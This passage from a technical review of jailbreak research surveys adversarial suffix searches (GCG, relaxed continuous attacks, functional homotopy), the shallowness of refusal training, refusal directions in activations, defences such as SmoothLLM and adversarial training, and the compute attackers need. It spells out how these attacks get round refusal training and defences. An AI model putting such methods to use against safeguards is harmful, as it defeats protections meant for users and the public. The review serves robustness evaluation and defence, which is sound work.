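A proof that no relaxed input reaches a given loss would also prove, by the inequality above, that no token string reaches it. A successful relaxed attack shows only that the model can still produce the reply when given inputs that may not match any text. That is itself a threat for an open-weight model, but a company's interface accepts only text, so an attacker using it still has to find tokens.

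A failed search over continuous vectors doesn't prove that no attack exists, because gradient descent can miss one. Circuit breakers are a defence that diverts the internal activity behind harmful replies. Their developers reported that continuous-vector attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on a defended Mistral model and 9.6% on a defended Llama 3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the optimizer and starting point, and to 100% on both models by also checking replies throughout the search. The same attack succeeded every time on three models without the defence, so its success rate can't distinguish a well-defended model from a poorly defended one.

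Free-vector attacks may still help to rank models. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared fast tests with a full set of attacks across models. Free-vector attacks and plain harmful requests both predicted the full results, with a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94, using about a thousandth of the compute. Since plain requests involve no relaxation, the prediction may reflect how strongly a model refuses in general. A correlation across models also can't establish whether a working string exists for any one request.

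### Changing the model instead of the tokens

Homotopy is a general method for hard optimization problems. It deforms an easy problem into the hard one in small steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next step. One example is gradually forcing blends towards the corners of the simplex. In the two-token case, this would still end at a loss of 6, because both corners are bad.

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, left the tokens discrete and varied the model's weights, which are already continuous. They made a series of versions of a model, running from one that had lost much of its refusal training back to the original. Write $\mathcal{L}_p(s)$ for the loss of suffix $s$ on the version with weights $p$, and collect the suffixes that are good enough:

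$$S_p(a) = \{\, s : \mathcal{L}_p(s) \le a \,\}$$

If moving from weights $p'$ to $p$ changes no suffix's loss by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$S_{p'}(a) \subseteq S_p(a + \varepsilon)$$

Because each version differs only slightly from the next, every suffix that works on one nearly works on the next, and a few token swaps may be enough to repair it. These differences add up over the series, so a suffix that works on the weakest version may not work on the original without those repairs.

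On the original Llama 2, this approach found working suffixes for 99.5% of 200 requests. GCG found them for 63.5% with the same limit of 1,000 iterations, and random token swaps found them for 37.5%. Wang and colleagues also used random swaps, so the improvement over random search came from the series of models. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 76.5% for this approach, 59.0% for GCG and 47.0% for random search.

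These results give an upper bound on the detection rate $r$, the share of solvable requests on which a search succeeds. At least 199 of the Llama 2 requests had a working suffix, and GCG found one for 127, so its detection rate was at most 64%. On Llama 3 it was at most 77%. Both bounds depend on the judge having correctly identified which replies complied. At least 72 of GCG's 73 failures on Llama 2 were failures of the search, so they are not evidence of the model's robustness.

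The results also suggest that changing the weights as well as the tokens may open a way around a ridge like the one between abb and ddd, through suffixes that have a low loss on a slightly different model. Wang and colleagues followed such a route for nearly every request on Llama 2. They didn't measure how much the solution sets of neighbouring versions overlap, though, and their success doesn't imply that the original model's solutions lie within a few swaps of one another. In a variant trained on other data, the versions closest to the original were consistently the hardest to attack, which would fit the set of solutions shrinking as refusal gets stronger.

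### Training against relaxed attacks

Defenders use relaxations to save computation. In adversarial training, an inner search finds an input that makes the model misbehave, and training then teaches the model to refuse it. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that, by its calculations, one training example takes 2,570 passes through the model with GCG and 20 with a relaxed attack. It estimates that the relaxed attack reduces computation over the whole of training by a factor of 299.

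Experiments are needed to tell whether training against continuous attacks also protects against token attacks, because the training covers only a small part of the relaxed space. A model that refused at every point in that space would refuse every token string, since each string is one of those points. But Xhonneux and colleagues moved each embedding of the request by at most 5% to 10% of a typical embedding's length. Two embeddings of typical length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so a region this small would rarely contain a second token.

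In their own tests, training with attacks lowered GCG's success on every model, while the same fine-tuning without attacks gave no protection. Across variants of Google's Gemma, the loss under relaxed attack and the loss under GCG correlated at 0.99, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four variants. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded on two of the trained models.

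Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, ran a harder test. They removed the limit on distance, so that only the number of search steps limited the relaxed attack. Then they tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests with five attacks. One of these uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to write natural-looking prompts that would plausibly come before a given harmful reply. The table shows attack success rates:

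| Model and training | GCG | Natural-looking prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, relaxed attacks | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, natural-looking prompts | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, both | 8% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, relaxed attacks | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, both | 5% | 14% | 18% |

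Relaxed training protected well against GCG but hardly at all against natural-looking prompts. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error: missing the worst inputs near each training prompt, and using a training set that leaves out most of the ways people might phrase a request. Relaxed attacks address only the first, because a rephrased request can lie far from every training prompt.

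*MixAT* (2025) found the same pattern with 40 requests to Llama 3 8B. When the model was trained on relaxed attacks alone, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of the requests, PAIR on 70%, and at least one attack worked on 82.5%. Training that also applied relaxed attacks to paraphrased requests cut PAIR's success rate to 2.5% and the overall rate to 25%, but GCG's rose to 22.5%, a difference of six requests.

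Some of the protection may be a greater tendency to refuse. In Hu and colleagues' tests, relaxed training reduced Llama 3's compliance on a benchmark of harmless requests from 66% to 46%. GCG's success rate fell from 39% to 4%, but GCG is a discrete search that misses many working suffixes. Training may therefore have removed working suffixes or only made them harder for GCG to find. Running the series-of-models search on the trained model would help show which.

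## How does refusal training shape the landscape?

Refusal training may remove working suffixes or only make them harder to find, depending on what it changes in the model. In the models researchers have studied most closely, it mainly changed how replies begin, so a search can make substantial progress by targeting only the opening of the reply.

### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening cut the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B from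 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had learned from ordinary text that a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so refusal training could make them appear safe by changing only the first few words.

Refusal training seems to largely affect the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of the trained and base versions of a model at each position of a harmful answer, and the predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later. The researchers also supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat model continue. Its replies were harmful 42.1% of the time with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with forty, compared with almost never when none were supplied.

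The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \prod_{j \ge 2} p(h_j \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_{j-1})$$

Refusal training can make the probability of a whole target tiny by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose the first token of a 20-token target has a probability of one in a million, and each later token has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. The target loss is then 15.8, of which the first token contributes 13.8.

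A search on this target mostly has to make one unlikely token likely. Bhargava and colleagues found that short prompts can often do this, though they tested models without refusal training. The loss starts falling long before the model complies. Raising the first token's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 lowers the loss by 2.3, but the model would still almost always refuse.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training data. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening. Training therefore has few chances to penalize the text that would follow such an opening.

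Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason. Let $p$ be the probability that the model already gives to the correct next token, and $z$ the score from which it computes that probability. The training loss for the token changes with its score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model predicts the rest fairly confidently, so $p$ is higher and there is less left to learn. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradients at later positions almost vanish if $p$ approaches 1. However, in two base versions of Llama, they measured average probabilities of only around 0.5 at those positions. The gradient there is still half its maximum, so learning slows but doesn't stop. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that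 learning is also slower at later positions because tokens there contribute only to their own terms in the training loss.

### Making refusal deeper

One remedy is to train the model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's helpfulness, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. AdvBench is the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG.

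| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, 330 requests | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied, same requests | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Recovery training almost eliminated the effect of a supplied opening but only halved GCG's success on the same requests. If GCG's suffixes worked only by producing an opening, they should have done no better than a supplied one. But a suffix stays in the prompt throughout the reply, so it can keep weakening refusal after the opening. The comparison is imperfect because the supplied text came from harmful answers, while GCG optimizes for a sentence that agrees to help.

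Other remedies spread the effect of training over more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it commits to answering or refusing, and the changes due to training spread across that assessment. Overwriting the model's stated decision still changed how safe its reply was, so one point in the reply remains especially influential, though it comes later.

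*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a method that interrupts a reply in progress to insert the markers that normally open the model's turn. The model's internal state separates harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly at these markers than at the surrounding words, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer.

Training a model to keep refusing past the opening of its reply may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a reply could redirect it even after a long refusal, and they propose training models to recover from any point. A suffix search can't insert text into the reply, so it would have to find a suffix that gets the model to write such a passage.

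### Refusal as a direction

The first tokens of a reply depend on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and position, write $h(x)$ for the activation on instruction $x$. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

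$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h(x)$$

They computed this vector at several positions in every layer and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing every activation's component along that vector sharply reduced refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the benefits of yoga. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies much the same procedure to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

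Arditi and colleagues also studied how a working suffix affects the signal along this direction. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests produced a strong signal, and adding a random suffix left it strong. A suffix found by search reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal normally attended to the request, but with this suffix they attended mainly to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues caution that this analysis covers one model and one suffix.

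If refusal depends on one number, the strength of the activation along $r$, a suffix only has to lower that number, and many different suffixes might do so. This would help explain why solutions seem common. It wouldn't make the landscape smooth, because the number depends on the tokens through many layers of computation, so swapping one token can still change it unpredictably.

Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for whole sets of directions that control refusal. They described each set as a cone,

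$$\left\{ \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\}$$

without its zero point, where the vectors $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Removing a direction in such a cone tends to suppress refusal, and adding it tends to cause refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Removing one weakened another in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for directions that don't interfere in this way. They found several, and in a small Gemma model, removing more of them at once suppressed refusal more effectively. They then ran GCG with an extra loss term that favoured suffixes suppressing one of these independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Tokens can therefore affect more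 than one of the mechanisms behind refusal. However, the researchers trained all the directions on the same example replies, which they note may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

Directions also differ by type of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 types, such as refusing for safety or for lack of ability, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarizes, found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has stopped it from refusing, which a monitor could detect.

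*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* tested whether this geometry makes suffix search easier. The researchers replaced the target loss with the strength of the refusal direction, measured either at one layer and position or across the whole model. They ran each search for 200 steps on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, looking for one suffix that would work on many requests. The table gives the share of replies to new harmful requests that each check counted as successful attacks:

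| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, target loss | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, refusal direction at one point | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| GCG, refusal direction everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The suffixes removed refusal phrases but produced little harmful content, far less than removing the direction inside the model did. Longer searches might have come closer to that effect, because the searches were short and a suffix that works for many requests is harder to find than a suffix for one.

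The paper suggests that refusal may be spread across the model, because measuring the direction everywhere gave the best score on the phrase check. It also acknowledges that the broader objective may instead have scored best because it provides a richer gradient. The two judges disagree on which objective was better, so these results can't establish where refusal is or which objective gives the search an easier landscape.

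### How wide are the successful regions?

Small random changes often stop a suffix from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, started with GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce success to below 1%. According to the paper's text, inserting extra characters and replacing a contiguous block each had this effect, but according to a figure caption, it was replacing scattered characters that did.

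These changes are much larger than the single swaps that define neighbours in this landscape. The suffixes for Llama 2 averaged 95 characters. If such a suffix has 20 tokens, replacing ten scattered characters alters about eight tokens, and the damaged words may also split into more tokens. So a suffix can fail this test and still have many working neighbours one swap away.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured success as more characters changed. It fell gradually and levelled off above zero. They fitted the curve

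$$\text{success}(k) = a\,e^{-bk} + c$$

where $k$ is the number of changed characters. Their fits for GCG suffixes on Llama 2 give:

| Characters changed | Scattered | In one block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

The fits are rough, since the two curves should agree when no characters are changed but give 30.5% and 20.8%. Still, scattered changes clearly did more damage, consistent with the caption in Robey and colleagues' paper. A block of ten characters overlaps only three or four tokens, so the number of altered tokens may explain the difference.

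Each additional scattered change removed about 31% of the success rate above its final level of 1.3%, so most suffixes that still worked would still work after one more change. This suggests that working suffixes usually have other working suffixes close by. The final levels, 1.3% for scattered changes and 4.3% for blocks, could reflect a few unusually robust suffixes or errors by the judge. Robey and colleagues found that a model given a heavily garbled prompt often replies that the prompt makes no sense, and that several judges count this reply as a successful attack.

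They built a defence, SmoothLLM, on this fragility. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, gets a reply to every copy and lets a judge decide which replies comply. It then returns one of the replies on the majority side, with a tie counting as safe. If each changed copy fails to elicit a harmful reply with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the defence succeeds with probability

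$$\sum_{i \ge N/2} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^{i} (1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack 99.4% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but only 37% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.4. The vote therefore helps when most changed copies fail, but it can do harm when most still work.

In Robey and colleagues' tests, making scattered changes to more than six copies of the prompt kept GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With two copies, the rate fell to between 14% and 40% on Vicuna and between 3% and 11% on Llama 2, depending on the kind of change. The defence requires the model to generate a reply for every copy, and the random changes also affect ordinary requests. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

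An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, tests it harder. GCG can't calculate a gradient through the random changes and the vote, so Robey and colleagues attacked a differentiable stand-in for the defence and tried the resulting suffixes on the real one. These suffixes were no more successful than those designed for the undefended model. Suffixes that better withstand the defence may be rare, or the stand-in may have been poorly suited to finding them.

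Two later studies of SmoothLLM don't settle this, because neither adapted its attacks to the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 fluent prompts from public sources on six newer open models. The average success rate was 13.33% without SmoothLLM and 15.17% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The harmful intent of a fluent prompt lies in its overall meaning, which survives a few misspellings. The fragility that Robey and colleagues measured is therefore a property of optimized suffixes, and SmoothLLM offers little protection against prompts without it.

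### Low loss without compliance

A suffix can make the target opening $t$ likely without making the model comply. The chance of compliance combines two cases:

$$P(\text{comply}) = p(t)\,P(\text{comply} \mid t) + \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr)\,P(\text{comply} \mid \text{not } t)$$

The search tries to raise $p(t)$. Qi and colleagues supplied the opening themselves, which is equivalent to setting $p(t)$ to 1. Even then, the original Llama 2 chat model produced harmful replies only 42% to 57% of the time, and the version with recovery training did so less than 5% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same target loss but very different chances of complying. A search on a model with recovery training may drive the loss almost to zero while the model still refuses.

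The size of the gap also depends on how researchers count success. Tan and colleagues compared a simple check for the absence of refusal phrases with the judgement of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding requests | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, coding requests | 80.6% | 63.4% |

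On AdvBench, GPT-4o rejected at least a third of the apparent successes on Qwen and two-fifths of those on Llama. The phrase check was useless on GPT-OSS-20B because that model rarely uses the standard refusal phrases in its written reasoning. GPT-4o judged attacks on GPT-OSS-20B successful on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of coding requests.

Tan and colleagues attribute the lower success on larger models to a more complex loss landscape, but they did not measure that complexity. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports a similar decline within Google's Gemma 3 family, from 57.7% at one billion parameters to 33.6% at four billion and zero at 12 billion. It suggests that larger models may spread refusal over more directions, but it did not measure this in the models it attacked. These success rates come from a phrase check, which scored the attack on the smallest Gemma model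 at 100% after the suffix had made the model's replies incoherent.

Wollschläger and colleagues measured directions in the models' activations, and larger Qwen 2.5 models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. How this affects the losses of neighbouring suffixes remains unknown.

### Uninformative gradients

A defence can also hide solutions without removing them. In the invented table of 64 suffixes, suppose a defence changed every loss above 1 to 6. The suffix ddd would still be a solution, but the other 63 would all have the same loss, so no swap would lower the loss unless the search was already one swap away from ddd. Picking suffixes at random would take 64 tries on average to find ddd, while on the original table a search that restarted after each failure needed only 1.7 runs.

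When SmoothLLM defends a model, a suffix that stops working after a few characters change is no longer a solution. A suffix that survives such changes still is, but SmoothLLM's majority vote provides no gradient for the search to follow towards it.

Two other defences leave the gradient usable but make it less helpful to an attacker. Du and colleagues add local optima that can lead the search to harmless replies. After recovery training, the gradient may still be an accurate guide to lowering the target loss, but a lower loss is less likely to lead to compliance.

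An evaluator can start by computing the exact loss for a few thousand random swaps. If almost all the losses are equal, the objective is flat, and the evaluator needs a different objective. If the losses vary but the first-order estimates don't predict them, the problem is the gradient. The evaluator should run the same test on the undefended model, because the estimates are often poor even there.

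Evaluators can also compare gradient-guided search with search that uses no gradients. On an ordinary model, random swaps usually do worse than swaps proposed by gradient. If random swaps do at least as well on the defended model with the same number of exact evaluations, the defence has probably made the gradient uninformative. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) treats gradient-free methods, such as PAIR, as the only ones suitable for adaptive attacks on this kind of defence. Evaluators can also use a smooth stand-in like Robey and colleagues', but its failure is hard to interpret unless they also check how well its losses track the real system's.

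To check whether solutions remain, which neither comparison establishes, the evaluator can test the defended model with suffixes that work on the undefended one. A single success that the judge confirms proves that the defence left at least one solution. If every suffix fails, other solutions may still exist. Stronger continuous attacks similarly succeeded on the circuit-breaker models after weaker ones had mostly failed.

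An evaluator could also plant a solution by training a copy of the defended model to output a harmless code word whenever a particular random suffix appears. The evaluator could then estimate the detection rate $r$ by running the search on many such copies, with the code word as the target. A planted suffix may be harder to find than a natural one, because training on a single string may leave very few similar strings that also work. The evaluator should therefore plant the same suffixes in copies of the undefended model too. If the search finds them there but misses them in the defended copies, its failures on the defended model are weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

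## What does a search cost in compute?

Security engineers rate a safeguard by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to defeat it. A four-letter password has 456,976 possible values. A person typing one guess every ten seconds needs up to 53 days to try them all, while a computer testing a million per second needs less than half a second. A work factor is therefore useful only alongside an estimate of the attacker's resources.

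GCG often finds a working suffix in 256,000 checks or fewer, without trying every possibility. When it succeeds on a request, the compute it used is an upper limit on that request's work factor, because a better search might use less.

*Risk Under Pressure* measures effort in FLOPs because the number of operations in a given procedure mostly doesn't depend on the processor, the software or the rental price, unlike its running time and dollar cost. FLOPs are also a common unit for the compute used by gradients, generated replies and judges' verdicts.

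### The cost of one step

Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying vectors by tables of learned numbers, its parameters. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass over $T$ tokens in a model with $P$ parameters therefore takes about

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2PT$$

The formula ignores the comparisons that attention layers make between tokens. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, these add a fraction of about $T/8D$ to the compute, where $D$ is the length of an embedding. For 100 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 entries, that is 0.3%. For models that send each token through only part of the network, $P$ should include only the parameters that a token uses.

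In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. For each table of parameters, it computes how the loss depends on the table and on the table's input, and each calculation takes as many operations as the forward pass did. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, found ratios between 1 and 3 for different networks, usually 2. A suffix search never changes the parameters, so it can skip their gradients and save about half of the backward pass.

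*Risk Under Pressure* nevertheless counts GCG's gradient as three forward passes: two for a full backward pass and one more for ranking the tokens. If the search then checks $K$ candidates exactly, a step costs

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx (K + 3) \times 2PT$$

With 8 billion parameters, 100 tokens and 128 candidates, this comes to $131 \times 1.6 \times 10^{12}$, or about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs (210 trillion operations, or 210 TFLOPs). The exact checks make up 98% of the total, so counting the gradient as two passes or four barely changes it. With GCG's original 512 candidates and 500 steps, the same formula gives $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs for a full run.

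The count also depends on how efficient the software is. All the candidates share the text before the suffix, so a program can process that text once and store the result. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) allows for such savings and puts an average GCG step with 512 candidates on Llama 3.1 8B at $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, equivalent to processing about 43 tokens per candidate. Processing 100 tokens per candidate would take more than twice as much compute to find the same suffix.

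### Risk against compute

Each point on a risk-compute curve corresponds to a limit on the number of steps. Let $t_i$ be the step at which request $i$ first succeeds, and $c$ the cost of a step. If the attacker allows up to $\lambda$ steps for each of $n$ requests, the curve passes through the point with

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\#\{i : t_i \le \lambda\}}{n}, \qquad \text{compute} = \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\lambda, t_i)$$

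Suppose there are four requests and a limit of three steps. One request succeeds at the first step, another at the third, and the other two fail. The attacker has used ten steps, or 2.5 per request, to reach a risk of 50%. At 210 TFLOPs per step, that is 525 TFLOPs per request. But it is 1,050 TFLOPs per success, because that figure also includes the compute used on the failed requests, as in the restart formula $b/p$.

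*Risk Under Pressure* drew these curves for ten open models and three kinds of attack. The gradient-search attack was GCG, with 128 candidates per step. PAIR used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite the request. JailBroken put the request into a ready-made template chosen at random at each step. An 8-billion-parameter judge model evaluated the reply after every step, and the attack stopped once it classified a reply as harmful. The researchers ran each combination with ten random seeds.

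The table gives the average compute per request, in TFLOPs, at which half of HarmBench's 200 requests had succeeded. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets. The four versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, come from successive stages of its training.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
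| Qwen2.5, 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, example replies | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, preferences | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4B, safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

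Among the Qwen2.5 models, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 TFLOPs, while the number of parameters rose about 15-fold. If the search accounts for nearly all the compute, each step takes about 15 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, and GCG needed only about a third more steps. Most of the increase would then come from the larger model's size, rather than from greater resistance to the search.

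That split depends on how the judge is counted. At the lengths the paper reports, the judge reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes 32 TFLOPs whichever model is under attack. The search takes only about 13 TFLOPs per step on the smallest model. If the judge's full compute is included, a step on the largest model takes about five times as much compute as one on the smallest, so the 20-fold rise in total compute implies about four times as many steps.

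The published totals seem to leave out much of the judge's compute. Templates reached 50% on the smallest model at 8 TFLOPs, but the paper's formula gives four times that for a single verdict from the judge. The ratios between models are therefore safer to use than the absolute amounts, although they would also change if all of the judge's compute were included.

Later training didn't always make Tulu 3 harder to attack. The version trained on example replies was the most resistant to all three attacks. Two further stages, one using comparisons between replies and one using tasks with answers a program can check, brought GCG's success rate back above 50% and raised the templates' rate to 90%. The paper attributes this to preference data with few adversarial prompts and to rewards that give little weight to careful refusals, but it didn't test either explanation.

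Safety training raised the compute that PAIR and the templates needed against Qwen3, but it nearly doubled GCG's success rate after ten steps. The paper notes that the training used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made GCG more effective.

An average over requests can also hide large differences between topics. On the safety-trained Qwen3 model, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests. Most of the main patterns reappeared on JailbreakBench, including a 20-fold rise for GCG between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

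On every model in the table, GCG either needed the most compute to reach 50% or failed to reach it. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it used ten times as much compute as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. Some of PAIR's apparent successes may be harmless answers, though, because the judge receives the rewritten prompt and not the original request. In one of the paper's examples, a request about illegal downloads gradually becomes a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge scores the answer as a success.

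The searches also stopped after at most ten steps, so the figures cover only the start of a search. Ten steps with 128 candidates each involve 1,280 exact checks, 0.5% of the original GCG budget. Each step changes one token, so at least half of the 20-token suffix remains unchanged. "Not reached" may therefore mean only that the attack needed more than ten steps.

The limit also makes the compute estimate sensitive to small differences in success rate near the 50% threshold. GCG's success rate on the version of Tulu 3 trained on preferences was only 52% after ten steps, and a rate just below 50% would have changed the estimate from 521 TFLOPs to infinity. Comparing the whole curves avoids this problem, but the curves don't show what happens after the last step.

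### Searching or sampling

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. In another example from *Risk Under Pressure*, a template that had failed at the second step succeeded at the tenth. An attacker can therefore use compute to improve the prompt or to request more replies to it.

Beyer and colleagues compared the two costs on Llama 3.1 8B. Generating another 256-token reply to a prompt takes $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs. A GCG step costs as much as 87 such replies, and the steps of other attacks range from 26 to about 420:

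| Attack | FLOPs per step | Equivalent number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | $9.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 26 |
| BEAST | $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ | 58 |
| GCG | $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 87 |
| GCG with REINFORCE objective | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 370 |
| AutoDAN | $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 420 |

AutoDAN starts from hand-written attack prompts and uses a language model to paraphrase them. The REINFORCE objective takes a lot of compute because the search generates and judges whole replies as it runs. A separate summary in the paper gives slightly different ratios, including 92 for GCG.

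If every attack is given the same number of steps, AutoDAN uses 16 times as much compute as PAIR. Comparing attacks by number of queries is also misleading. A standard GCG run counts as one query because it generates a single reply at the end, but its 500 steps use as much compute as about 43,000 replies. An attack that sends 1,000 prompts without any search counts as 1,000 queries, though it uses far less compute than the GCG run.

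Beyer and colleagues looked for a better way to divide compute between search steps and replies by running five attacks on four models with 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step, generated many replies to each, and then calculated what different combinations of steps and replies would have achieved. The most efficient combination, a shorter search with 100 to 200 replies, matched the harmfulness of a standard attack with up to 100 times less compute. With equal compute, extra replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

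The next table compares GCG with repeating the original request. An attack counts as successful if the judge finds at least one of its replies harmful. A 250-step GCG search on Llama 3.1 8B uses about 22 times as much compute as generating 1,000 replies to the original request.

| Model | GCG, 1 reply | GCG, 50 replies | No search, 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 45% |
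| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 6% | 37% | 9% |

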